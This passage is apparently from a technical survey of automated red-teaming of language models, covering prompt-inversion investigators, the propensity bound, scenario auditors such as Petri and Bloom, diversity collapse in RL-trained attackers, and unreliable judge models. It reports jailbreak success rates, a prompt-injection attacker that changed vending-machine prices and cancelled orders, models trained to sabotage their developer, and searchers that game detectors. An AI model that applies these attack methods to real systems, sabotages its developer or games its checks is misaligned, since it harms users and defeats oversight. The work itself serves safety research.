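Suppose a "repeat after me" prompt has a prior probability of one in a billion and produces y 90% of the time, while the fox prompt has a prior probability of one in a million and produces y 50% of the time. Maximising only the probability of y selects the first prompt. But the fox prompt is more than 500 times as likely under the posterior, because its prior probability is a thousand times higher.

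#### Three stages of training

Guessing a prompt from an output is hard, but getting an output from a prompt only requires running the target model. Li and colleagues therefore had the target continue a million passages from the web, then trained the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation. After this training, the investigator writes prompts on the right topic, but they often fail to produce the exact output.

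In the next stage, preference training, the investigator writes several prompts for each output, and the researchers compare them in pairs by p(y | x). They then use direct preference optimisation, which makes the better prompt of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. This approximates the objective above with equal weights. Some of the resulting investigators wrote little except requests to repeat the string.

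To find other strategies, Li and colleagues train further investigators with the reward

log p(y | x) − λ log r_old(x | y), where λ = β₁ − β₂,

and r_old is a mixture of the investigators from earlier rounds. If λ is 0.5, a prompt to which the mixture gives probability e⁻¹⁰ earns a bonus of 5, and one to which it gives e⁻⁴⁰ earns a bonus of 20. A new investigator can therefore do well with a less effective prompt if the old ones would hardly ever have written it. The researchers add each new investigator to the mixture and repeat. This is a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which handles a difficult objective by repeatedly solving a simpler, linear approximation to it and averaging the solutions.

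One later round produced prompts that open with a topic or source that leads naturally to the desired words. For the string "most inexhaustible source of magic", the prompt introduced a famous quotation from J. K. Rowling and stopped just before those words.

Li and colleagues tested the investigators on 4,096 strings written by Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Scores closer to zero mean the string was more likely to appear.

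| Investigator | Average score | Average of the best score per string | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse model | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After preference training | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Mixture of four rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The mixture's prompts are worse on average than those from preference training, but the best of several prompts is better. Variety is therefore useful to testers who can try a few prompts per behaviour, even if they need only one that works.

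#### Behaviours described in words

Most failures can't be defined by an exact string, so Li and colleagues write a rubric, which consists of a question about the reply and the answer the judge must give for the reply to satisfy it. One model writes a reply that would satisfy the rubric, and the investigator then writes a prompt to produce that reply. Having the investigator write a prompt directly from the rubric worked much less well.

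The method has been used to bring out common misconceptions, such as the belief that bulls charge at matadors' capes because red angers them. The investigator asked, without mentioning colour, which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull. The target replied that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to attack.

The full method succeeded on 85.2% of the misconceptions when given 25 attempts at each. The reverse model alone reached 81.7%, so most of the success came from writing prompts on the right topic and trying many times. The judge was the same small model as the target, which makes it a weak check on the target's facts. Preference training made a much larger difference on a set of 50 harmful requests that the target should have refused, raising the success rate from 42% to 98%.

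The prompts from that test also worked on 98% of the requests against Llama-3.3 70B, a larger model of the same family. They worked on only 16% to 28% against GPT-4o, depending on where the prompt was placed, and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this success may have come from attacks written by people, because the reverse model was trained on real chatbot conversations, which can include such attacks. When Li and colleagues trained it on synthetic conversations instead, the rates for GPT-4o and Claude fell to between 0% and 8%, while the Llama rates stayed at 88% or more.

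### A smoother reward for rare behaviour

When prompts are meant to elicit an exact string, preference training can compare two of them even if both are very unlikely to work, because the target's probability of producing the string shows which is closer. For a behaviour described in words, the searcher has no such number and has to sample replies and have the judge score them. If the behaviour is rare, nearly every reply scores zero. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the work of the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, presents the propensity bound as an answer to this problem.

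Suppose the behaviour being searched for is replying in Russian to an English question. One prompt causes it once in a million replies, and another once in 10,000. The second prompt is a hundred times better, but if the search samples 100 replies to each, they will almost certainly all be in English.

To compute the propensity bound, the searcher takes replies from a different model, the proposal, which shows the behaviour readily. The proposal might be a modified copy of the target that usually answers in Russian. The searcher then calculates how likely the target was to write those replies.

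Let B be the set of replies that show the behaviour, p(y | x) the target's probability of reply y, and q(y | x) the proposal's. Assume for now that the proposal always shows the behaviour. The probability that the searcher wants to raise is

P(B | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over the replies in B.

Multiplying and dividing by q(y | x), as in importance sampling, turns this into an average over replies from the proposal:

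P(B | x) = average of p(y | x) / q(y | x).

This average is hard to estimate, because a few replies with enormous ratios may make up most of it. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log P(B | x) ≥ average of [ log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) ].

The right-hand side is the propensity bound in its simplest form. Every reply from the proposal contributes a number to it, even if the target would never produce that reply in testing. For the two prompts above, log P(B | x) is −13.8 and −9.2. With a good proposal, the bound comes close to these values, so the searcher can see that the second prompt is better and keep improving it.

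In practice, the judge gives a graded score S(x, y), and the proposal does not always succeed. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the reward for one sampled reply as

λ S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x), with y drawn from q,

where λ sets how much the score counts. By the same argument, its average is a lower bound on log E[ e^(λS) ], with the expectation taken over the target's own replies. The exponential gives high-scoring replies a large weight even if they are rare.

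Unlike the failure predictor in the humanoid experiments, a lower bound cannot overestimate the danger. If its true value for some prompt is −1 in the simple case, the behaviour appears in at least e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the target's replies, no matter how much optimisation went into finding the prompt. Sampling noise and the judge's errors can still misdirect the search.

The bound can be far too low, however. In the simple case, the gap between log P(B | x) and the bound is exactly

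KL( q(y | x) ‖ p(y | x, B) ),

where p(y | x, B) is the distribution of the target's own replies among those that show the behaviour. Suppose the proposal always gives the same Russian reply, which accounts for a tenth of the target's Russian replies. The gap is then log 10, or 2.3. If the proposal writes Russian that the target would never write, the gap may be huge. A gap that is the same for every prompt does no harm, because the searcher only compares prompts. If the gap varies, the searcher may prefer a prompt merely because it suits the proposal.

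Xun and colleagues tested how closely a proposal can match p(y | x, B). They sampled a billion short replies from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and looked for behaviours that a program can check, such as profanity or a Chinese character. This gave them real examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000 replies, which they could compare with each method's output.

No method was accurate while using little computation. Telling the model to show the behaviour took little computation, but adding more stopped helping after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training the model on real examples of the behaviour became better only after about a million runs, most of them spent finding the examples, which is the work a proposal is supposed to avoid. In one comparison, the KL divergence, which is the gap between the propensity bound and the true log-probability, was 25.2 for a proposal built from instructions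 and 4.3 for one trained on real examples. The bound would therefore understate the behaviour's probability by a factor of nearly 90 billion with the instruction-based proposal and about 74 with the trained one.

The bound has nevertheless guided searches that found serious failures. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles Transluce, the laboratory used the bound to train investigators against open-weight versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3. The investigators had to write realistic prompts, and they discovered previously unknown behaviours, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to ordinary-looking prompts.

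### Auditors that build whole scenarios

All these methods search for a single prompt, but many failures of AI agents appear only in a longer scenario where the agent has a job, tools and a reason to misbehave. In October 2025, Anthropic released *Petri*, an open-source program in which one language model, the auditor, builds such scenarios for the target. A person supplies short seed instructions describing what to explore. The auditor simulates the situation over many turns and, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), changes its tactics during the conversation. A judge model then scores the transcripts and flags the worst for people to review.

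Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, cooperation with misuse, and whistleblowing. The seed instructions set the auditor's starting point, so Petri suits a tester who wants to explore many kinds of behaviour quickly.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) instead examines one behaviour in depth. The tester names the behaviour, and an auditor model works out what would count as an example, invents varied scenarios where it might occur, and runs them with the target. A judge scores each transcript. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models and report that the judge's scores correlate strongly with their own labels. The result is how often the behaviour occurs in invented scenarios, so, like an attack success rate, it can be used to compare models but does not measure the behaviour's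 frequency in ordinary use.

*BLOOM-WILT*, a 2026 extension of Bloom, argues that Bloom finds few examples because it does not adapt to the target. *BLOOM-WILT* optimises both the auditor's inputs and the target's outputs. The auditor plays each scenario several times and revises its strategy after seeing the earlier scores. When the target responds, the program combines the target's normal probabilities for each token with those it would have under instructions to show the behaviour, and excludes tokens that are too unlikely under the normal probabilities.

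The paper compares these with other methods using the same amount of compute. The table shows the average judge score for Qwen3.5-4B's encouragement of self-harm, as a percentage of the maximum score.

| What the search changes | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Bloom, best of several conversations) | 51.0% |
| Text added to the auditor's message, chosen token by token (two methods) | 31.7% and 33.5% |
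| The auditor's strategy | 66.2% |
| The target's choice of words | 99.5% |
| Both strategy and choice of words | 100% |

Adding text token by token did worse than repeating the conversation, though neither method used gradients here. Revising the strategy did better, without changing the target.

The scores near 100% are harder to interpret, because changing how the target chooses its words produces a different policy. *BLOOM-WILT* replies that the normal target assigns the resulting text at least as high a probability per token as it assigns its own text. The geometric mean of the token probabilities was 37% with the changed sampling and 28% without. But any particular 100-token reply is extremely improbable at either figure, and a developer needs to know the total probability of all the replies that show the behaviour. The paper proposes using the transcripts for training and for testing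 monitors. They are useful examples of what the target could write, but they do not show that the normal target would write such things in nearly 100% of conversations.

The paper also tests for a harmless behaviour, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, a habit that ChatGPT once picked up in training. When a student asked why food browns as it cooks, Llama-3.2-3B compared the chemistry to the social life of a goblin tribe.

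### Searches by developers and laboratories in 2026

Several searches in 2026 aimed at failures that ordinary users might meet. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user queries, described in plain language, that often make a model break its developer's guidelines. These categories are broad enough to come up in real use, whereas a single optimised prompt may be something nobody would ever type.

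The largest published collection is Transluce's *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which looked for odd or harmful replies to a single message in six models with openly available weights. The researchers used a white-box search that gradually evolves prompts towards a behaviour and a black-box search that writes and tests prompts in bulk. Together, the searches found more than 1,300 patterns of such replies, which the researchers published with over 175,000 transcripts.

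Some behaviours are mild, such as inventing a name for the user. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not know why. Other behaviours are dangerous, including replies from two models that encouraged self-harm or suicide. When the researchers sampled many new replies to the same prompts, some behaviours appeared about 1% of the time and others consistently. Many are therefore repeatable reactions to particular prompts, even if those prompts are rare.

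The searches also exposed gaps in the judge's rubrics. Under an early version, the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as a recommendation of self-harm. People reviewed what the searches had found, and a language model rewrote the rubrics until the judge's verdicts consistently matched those of the reviewers.

Anthropic has used Petri to help assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. It also made the simulations more realistic, because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

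In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Anthropic researchers Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also tested whether such audits would catch a model working against the company. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, then had a person examine these and two harmless models with the help of an auditing agent. The person identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but the test included only five models, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing.

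OpenAI trained an AI attacker, GPT-Red, to look for security flaws. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, it specialises in prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In one test, it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed the prices and cancelled other customers' orders.

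GPT-Red learned by self-play against models that were learning to block it, so its training was not a search against a fixed policy. Once trained, it can attack a finished model like any other searcher.

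## Why do searches keep returning the same kinds of failure?

A searcher rewarded only when the target fails does best by repeating whatever works most often, as Perez and colleagues' searcher did with its questions about being invisible. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, explain that once reinforcement learning has found a few prompts that work, it keeps making them more likely and misses others that would work equally well.

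### How one failure mode crowds out another

Suppose a target has two failure modes. Type A prompts make it fail 60% of the time, and type B prompts 50% of the time. The searcher starts by writing equal numbers of each. After every round, it multiplies each type's share by the rate at which that type makes the target fail, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The ratio of A to B therefore grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 each round.

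| Rounds | Share of type B | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 14% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 59.7% |
| 40 | 0.07% | 60.0% |

The searcher gains five percentage points of success but almost stops finding a failure mode that was nearly as good. This can happen even if B is no worse. If both types succeed half the time but the searcher tries only a few prompts per round, one type will succeed more often by chance, and the next round starts from that imbalance. If a type has no successes in a round, its share of the prompts drops to zero and never recovers.

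Many recent searchers learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has a similar effect. The searcher writes a group of prompts for the same goal, and each prompt receives an advantage of

(r − r̄)/σ,

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and r̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. While A and B are equally common, r̄ is 0.55 and σ is about 0.5, so A's average advantage is about +0.1 and B's about −0.1. When A makes up 85% of the prompts, B's average falls to about −0.17. Training pushes B down even though it works half the time, because the rest of the group does slightly better.

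A KL penalty like the one Perez and colleagues used only partly prevents this. If the penalty has weight β, the best the searcher can do is to write each prompt x with probability proportional to

π_ref(x) · e^(R(x)/β),

where π_ref is the starting model and R(x) is the prompt's success rate. Suppose the starting model writes type A 1% of the time, type B 1% of the time, and otherwise writes harmless prompts that never work.

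| Penalty weight β | Type A | Type B | Harmless | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 23% | 15% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 9% | 75% | 14% |

With a weak penalty, the search stops finding one kind of failure, while a strong penalty keeps a better balance but leaves most prompts causing no failure at all. Hong and colleagues found the same trade-off, as no penalty weight produced prompts that were both varied and successful. Sampling words more randomly added some variety, but much less than rewarding new prompts directly.

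### Rewards for doing something different

Hong and colleagues add a novelty reward, which is smaller the more a new prompt resembles those the searcher has already written. Their program measures resemblance by counting shared short word sequences and by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. In the example above, each new prompt of type A would get a smaller novelty reward than the last, until prompts of type B had a higher total reward.

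The novelty rewards increased both the number and the variety of successful prompts against two models trained to follow instructions. Rewarding variety in the target's replies increased the variety of prompts less, because the searcher may already have used a prompt many times even if it brings out varied replies. The investigator agents' Frank–Wolfe step also depends on earlier searches, since it rewards prompts that earlier investigators would rarely have written.

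In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) try to get variety before training begins. A language model lists many specific goals, such as getting instructions for hijacking a car or for laundering money, and writes a yes-or-no question to judge whether each goal has been met. The searcher then learns to reach these goals. It still tended to reuse one tactic, such as asking for a satirical opinion piece, for different goals.

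To discourage this, the OpenAI researchers have the searcher make several attempts at the same goal. Each attempt after the first earns 1 minus its similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. Two attempts at the same goal are similar partly because they share a subject, so the program first removes the part of each embedding that describes goals. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, for robbery, satire and role play. A satirical request about robbery would be (1, 1, 0) and a role-play request about robbery would be (1, 0, 1), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. Removing the robbery number lowers the similarity to 0, so the searcher gets full credit for changing its tactic.

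The table gives their results against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three training runs. Diversity is the average embedding distance between attacks, and style diversity is the same measure with the goals removed.

| Searcher | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
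| Specific goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goals and several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Combining specific goals with repeated attempts kept much more variety than novelty rewards did. However, the success rates come from a general filter for harmful text. Judged by the questions written for each goal, the searchers that made several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to make the target produce something harmful, whatever the goal was.

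### Filling a grid one cell at a time

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) keeps different kinds of failure from competing with each other by storing them separately. It uses quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. Prompts are stored in a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings, with one prompt in each cell.

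At each step, the program picks a random prompt from the grid and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell, and the program discards the result if it is too similar to the original. A judge model then compares the target's replies to the new prompt and to the one already in the cell, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the less safe reply. The judge compares replies instead of scoring them because scores on a fixed scale would eventually reach the maximum, and the program could then no longer recognise a better prompt.

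After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the 100 prompts worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. An attack that works for one kind of crime is therefore a good starting point for another. But reusing attacks this way may also fill many cells with prompts that exploit the same weakness.

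However well A does, it can replace B only if both belong in the same cell, because each cell holds only one.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is trained to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. In the example, A would settle at 60/110, or 55%, of the prompts and B at 45%, and further training would not change these shares. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) applied the method to red-teaming after finding that searchers with novelty rewards still collapsed or failed to find effective attacks.

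However, the proportion applies to individual prompts, not failure modes. If type A has 1,000 possible wordings and type B has ten, A's total reward is 600 and B's is 5, so B gets less than 1% of the prompts.

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a newer target, Gemma 3 4B. The researchers first trained the searcher to imitate example attacks, then as a GFlowNet, and finally on its own most successful prompts. The last two stages raised the success rate from 8% to 79% and lowered the average similarity between prompts from 0.62 to 0.54. The researchers acknowledge that the similarity is still high, and they did not compare the method with novelty rewards or a grid. A searcher working in Turkish produced attacks that were more alike than those of one working in English, and its attacks lost much more of their success on a larger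 Gemma model. The researchers suggest that the lack of variety caused this larger drop.

Variety can also come from people. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics collected from the internet. Combining one request with two tactics gives more than eight trillion possibilities. A small neural network estimates how well each of 500 random combinations would work and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then draws a score for each combination from its range of plausible values, so uncertain combinations sometimes score highest. It never reuses a combination that has worked.

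Across 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B, random combinations of tactics worked 8.8% of the time. Zymet and colleagues' method worked 15.5% of the time when it favoured exploration and 45.0% when it favoured known successes. They report that it also found more varied attacks than random combination did, but it can still only combine tactics that somebody has already posted online.

### How quickly variety falls, and where the fall begins

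Two studies from November 2026 tracked searchers that were not rewarded for variety. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the searcher, which wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The reward depended only on whether a classifier judged an attack successful. After every two searcher updates, Tava briefly trained the target, Phi-4-mini, to refuse attacks that had worked. Each of the three runs had 24 searcher updates and 12 target updates.

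Tava measured variety by having the searcher write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests, averaging the embedding distance between attacks on the same request, and dividing by the untrained searcher's average. The searchers ended the three runs with 63%, 61% and 63% of their original variety. The share of requests on which the first attack worked against the original target rose from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. In two of the runs, variety first rose to as much as 166% of its starting value, and it did not fall below 75% in any run before update 10.

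Attacks that presented a request as fiction or a hypothetical question grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The attacks also became longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the searchers kept about 70% of their variety, so length explains some of the loss but not most of it.

The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared three new runs to find the step in training where the narrowing starts.

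| | Target updated | Target frozen | Target updated, searcher's learning rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety retained after 12 updates | 89.1% | 49.6% | 99.5% |
| Variety retained after 24 updates | 55.2% | 51.9% | 70.5% |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The searcher lost variety fastest when the target was frozen, which is the usual case when searching for a policy's failures. A searcher can therefore narrow even when the target doesn't change. Updating the target delayed the loss by about six updates but did not prevent it. Each column shows a single run, and runs can differ widely by chance early in training. However, the three runs in the earlier study, which all updated the target, also kept much more variety than the frozen run, with 70% to 76% left after 12 updates.

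It is unclear why updating the target helped at all. Resembling a recent success was about as useful straight after an update as before it, which suggests that the target had not learned to block whatever had just worked. Each update was small, at about 12 training steps, so heavier retraining might have a different effect.

According to Tava, the narrowing starts between the judge's verdict and the searcher's next attacks. In all 72 searcher updates in the earlier study, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks, so reinforcing success favours a narrower range from the first update. An attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded.

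Near the end of the run with an updated target, 83% to 88% of attacks opened with the same four words. Attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, much like A and B in the example. A few updates earlier, the others' average advantage had been between −0.12 and −0.18, close to the example's figure. Halving the learning rate slowed the narrowing, but it also slowed the rise in success. Changing the reward would test this explanation most directly, but Tava did not do that.

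### What diversity measures count

Different measures of variety can give different results for the same attacks. In the follow-up study, embedding distance fell by almost half in two of the runs, while a measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed. Even attacks that use the same idea rarely share such sequences. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of strategies became more even while the attacks within each strategy became more alike.

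A searcher can also raise a diversity score without finding a new failure. Beutel and colleagues found that their searcher could do this by adding arbitrary text to its attacks, so they penalised length. They also write that the attacks produced by training with novelty rewards looked fairly similar to a human reader despite seemingly high scores.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a searcher trained against GPT-4.1 almost always disguised its requests as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for less predictable wording raised the average embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowered a word-overlap score from 0.42 to 0.30, while the success rate dropped from 84% to 73%. The researchers read the new attacks and found documentaries, screenplays and training courses alongside the novels, but the searcher was still placing a harmful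 request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. If the target complies because of these settings, all these attacks belong to one failure mode.

Varied prompts can also lead to the same failure in the replies. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts to which Llama 2 gave replies that a classifier rated as toxic. The four prompts printed in the main text concern college football, a Chinese cook, becoming a doctor, and what a child can do for a parent. In each case the model wrongly corrects the user, an odd habit that few people would call toxic. One reply states that college football "is not a real or possible activity".

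Counting categories avoids some of these problems. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) divide attacks into 112 cells, one for each combination of 14 safety policies and eight languages. A cell counts as covered if more than 1,000 of 10,000 generated prompts succeed and differ enough in wording. Because a searcher could fill the cells with one very effective strategy, they also group the successful prompts by meaning and count the topics. But one trick applied to a hundred topics would still count as a hundred topics, and neither count estimates how many failure modes have not been found.

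A grid also has no cell for a failure that its designer did not think of. The Russian reply to the lifeboat question in Transluce's searches fits none of the usual categories of harm, so a searcher rewarded only for filling such a grid would get no reward for finding it.

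## When does a found input show a real failure?

A searcher can raise the judge's score by finding an input on which the target fails, or one on which the judge wrongly scores the reply as a failure. The score is a stand-in for real failure, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. A judge that is reliable on ordinary replies may be wrong about most of the replies that a search finds.

### Why most flags can be false

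Suppose a searcher tries 100,000 inputs, and the target fails on 1 in 1,000 of them. The judge catches all 100 failures but also flags 1 in 100 of the other 99,900 inputs, which adds 999 more flags. About 10 of every 11 flagged inputs are false alarms, even though the judge classified about 99% of the inputs correctly.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If the target's true failure rate is α, and the judge flags a share t of the true failures and a share f of everything else, the measured failure rate is on average

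tα + f(1 − α).

The judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is tα divided by this sum. A harder search can raise or lower precision, depending on which part of the sum it increases. The table assumes the judge catches every true failure.

| | True failure rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| Search that finds the target's failures | 50% | 1% | 1% |
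| Search that finds the judge's errors | 0.1% | 20% | 99.5% |

The searcher receives the same reward for a false flag as for a true one. If prompts that exploit one of the judge's errors get flagged slightly more often than prompts that trigger any of the target's real failures, they will crowd those prompts out, as type A prompts crowded out type B in the previous section.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case outside red-teaming in which an optimiser rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily. The new instructions made the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of those keywords, which raised the score without adding meaning.

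A search can also collect false flags by chance, without adapting to the judge. Many attacks sample several replies to each prompt and count a success if the judge flags any of them. If each harmless reply has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one in K replies is 1 − 0.99^K. That is 63% for 100 replies and 98% for 392, the number per prompt in one attack that Chouldechova and colleagues analysed. They use the formula to show how repeated attempts inflate success rates even with a perfect judge, but it also applies to false flags.

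### How often judges disagree with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures judges on the output of real attacks. The study ran five attacks, one of which was just asking, on four open-weight language models. People then labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its other figures fit the counts.) The labelling rules were not especially strict, because a reply counted as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked.

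Four other judges then rated a sample in which human labellers had marked half the replies as harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They would do better on ordinary conversations, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in the sample, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. But a search also returns only flagged replies, so its users face the same hard cases.

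Using several judges helps less than one might hope because they tend to make the same mistakes. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. The accuracy of three of the judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on replies that all the other judges had misjudged.

The judge's errors also change which attack looks best. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 versions of a prompt, each with small random changes to its characters. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is 71% with five flags and 92% with ten. Errors shared between flags make the real improvement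 smaller.

People rated flagged replies from late in an attack as no more harmful than those from the beginning. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that the attacks may be optimising for noise in the judge. It also offers the milder explanation that attacks get past refusals without making the resulting content worse. Since people labelled only flagged replies, the ratings can't show whether later stages produced more harmful replies overall.

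Other measurements vary widely. In a study by Hu and colleagues, two people reviewed 475 replies from commercial models that a GPT-4o judge had counted as successful attacks, and the reviewers confirmed 389 (82%). GPT-4o may be a better judge than StrongREJECT, but the two precision figures aren't a direct comparison because precision also depends on how often the attacks really work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), people agreed with 47 of 50 flags from a classifier that detects agents cheating on tasks. The benchmark's designers built the tasks to make cheating detectable, and they did not find the runs by searching for high scores on the classifier.

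A judge's accuracy on the examples its developers used to tune it can also be misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

Even a judge with the same accuracy on two targets can rank them wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each fail half the time. The judge assesses 80% of the replies from each correctly, but it misses more failures in the first and raises more false alarms about the second, so it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the judge used by open-source vulnerability scanners can significantly change the reported success rate, even when the attacks and replies stay the same.

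### Training a searcher on one detector, or on many goals

A searcher trained directly on one weak judge can learn to earn rewards without finding real failures, as NVIDIA researchers found in early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, April 2026). They trained each searcher for a single goal, using detectors from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. The malware detector only checks whether a reply contains code, because deciding whether code is harmful is very hard and often depends on who runs it. The searcher learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", which often produced some code and therefore earned a full reward, whether or not the code could do any harm. Searchers could also earn rewards by copying an example attack from their own instructions.

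The main design replaces the single detector with a wide range of goals, each described in words. For each goal, a large language model writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the target's reply. The searcher, a small model (Qwen3-8B), receives a goal, an example and a disguise, and writes an attack. After the target replies, a second language model answers the five questions. The searcher's reward is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output that contains no readable attack. Training uses GRPO, described in the previous section.

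The researchers trained on 15 goals, such as insults and profanity, and held back others, such as malware and code that relies on non-existent software packages. The table shows average success rates for the version that did best in validation.

| Goals | Judge used in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Language model with written questions | 33.9% | 85.0% |
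| Held back | garak's detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the held-back goals. Training carried over to new goals and a new kind of judge, though the gain was much smaller. The new goals may be harder. Part of the 85% may also come from errors shared by the training and test judges, which were both language models using the same kind of questions. Nobody checked enough of the successes by hand to settle this. Padmakumar and colleagues say they would have preferred human evaluation, but that the held-back goals in particular need specialists.

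They found no significant reward hacking in the runs with many goals, and suggest that the varied instructions and questions prevented it. This is plausible because a trick that satisfies one set of questions will often fail another, but the evidence comes mainly from reading samples.

The garak detectors produced both false positives and false negatives. Some targets refused the exact request but supplied code for a related or partial task, which the detectors could count as a success. In other cases the detector missed code, for example code in PowerShell, which it did not cover. Some held-back goals had a success rate of zero because the automatically written instructions no longer described what the detector checked for.

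The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those from the best of the trained searchers, although among the trained searchers, the more successful ones also produced more diverse attacks. Adding a reward for diversity improved diversity and success on held-back goals in one configuration, but training collapsed when the reward was added to the configuration that had worked best without it.

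### How realistic does an input have to be?

A correctly judged failure may still come from an input that would never occur in use. Some searches avoid this by staying within the normal input distribution, as the humanoid search did by drawing every candidate pose from it. Others, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, may return gibberish. Searches between these extremes can produce any text but are rewarded for likely text.

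Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, use such a reward to apply adaptive stress testing to language models. Their targets have learned to continue text but not to act as chatbots. The searcher adds a passage x to an ordinary Reddit conversation c, and the target continues with y. The reward is

w₁ U(y) + w₂ U(x, y) + w₃ log p(x | c) / length(x),

where U is the probability that the text is unsafe according to a judge called Llama Guard 3, p is the target's own probability for the passage, and the weights w set the importance of each term. The second term covers text that becomes unsafe only when the passage and the continuation are read together. The third rewards low perplexity, a measure of how surprising text is per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain at each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

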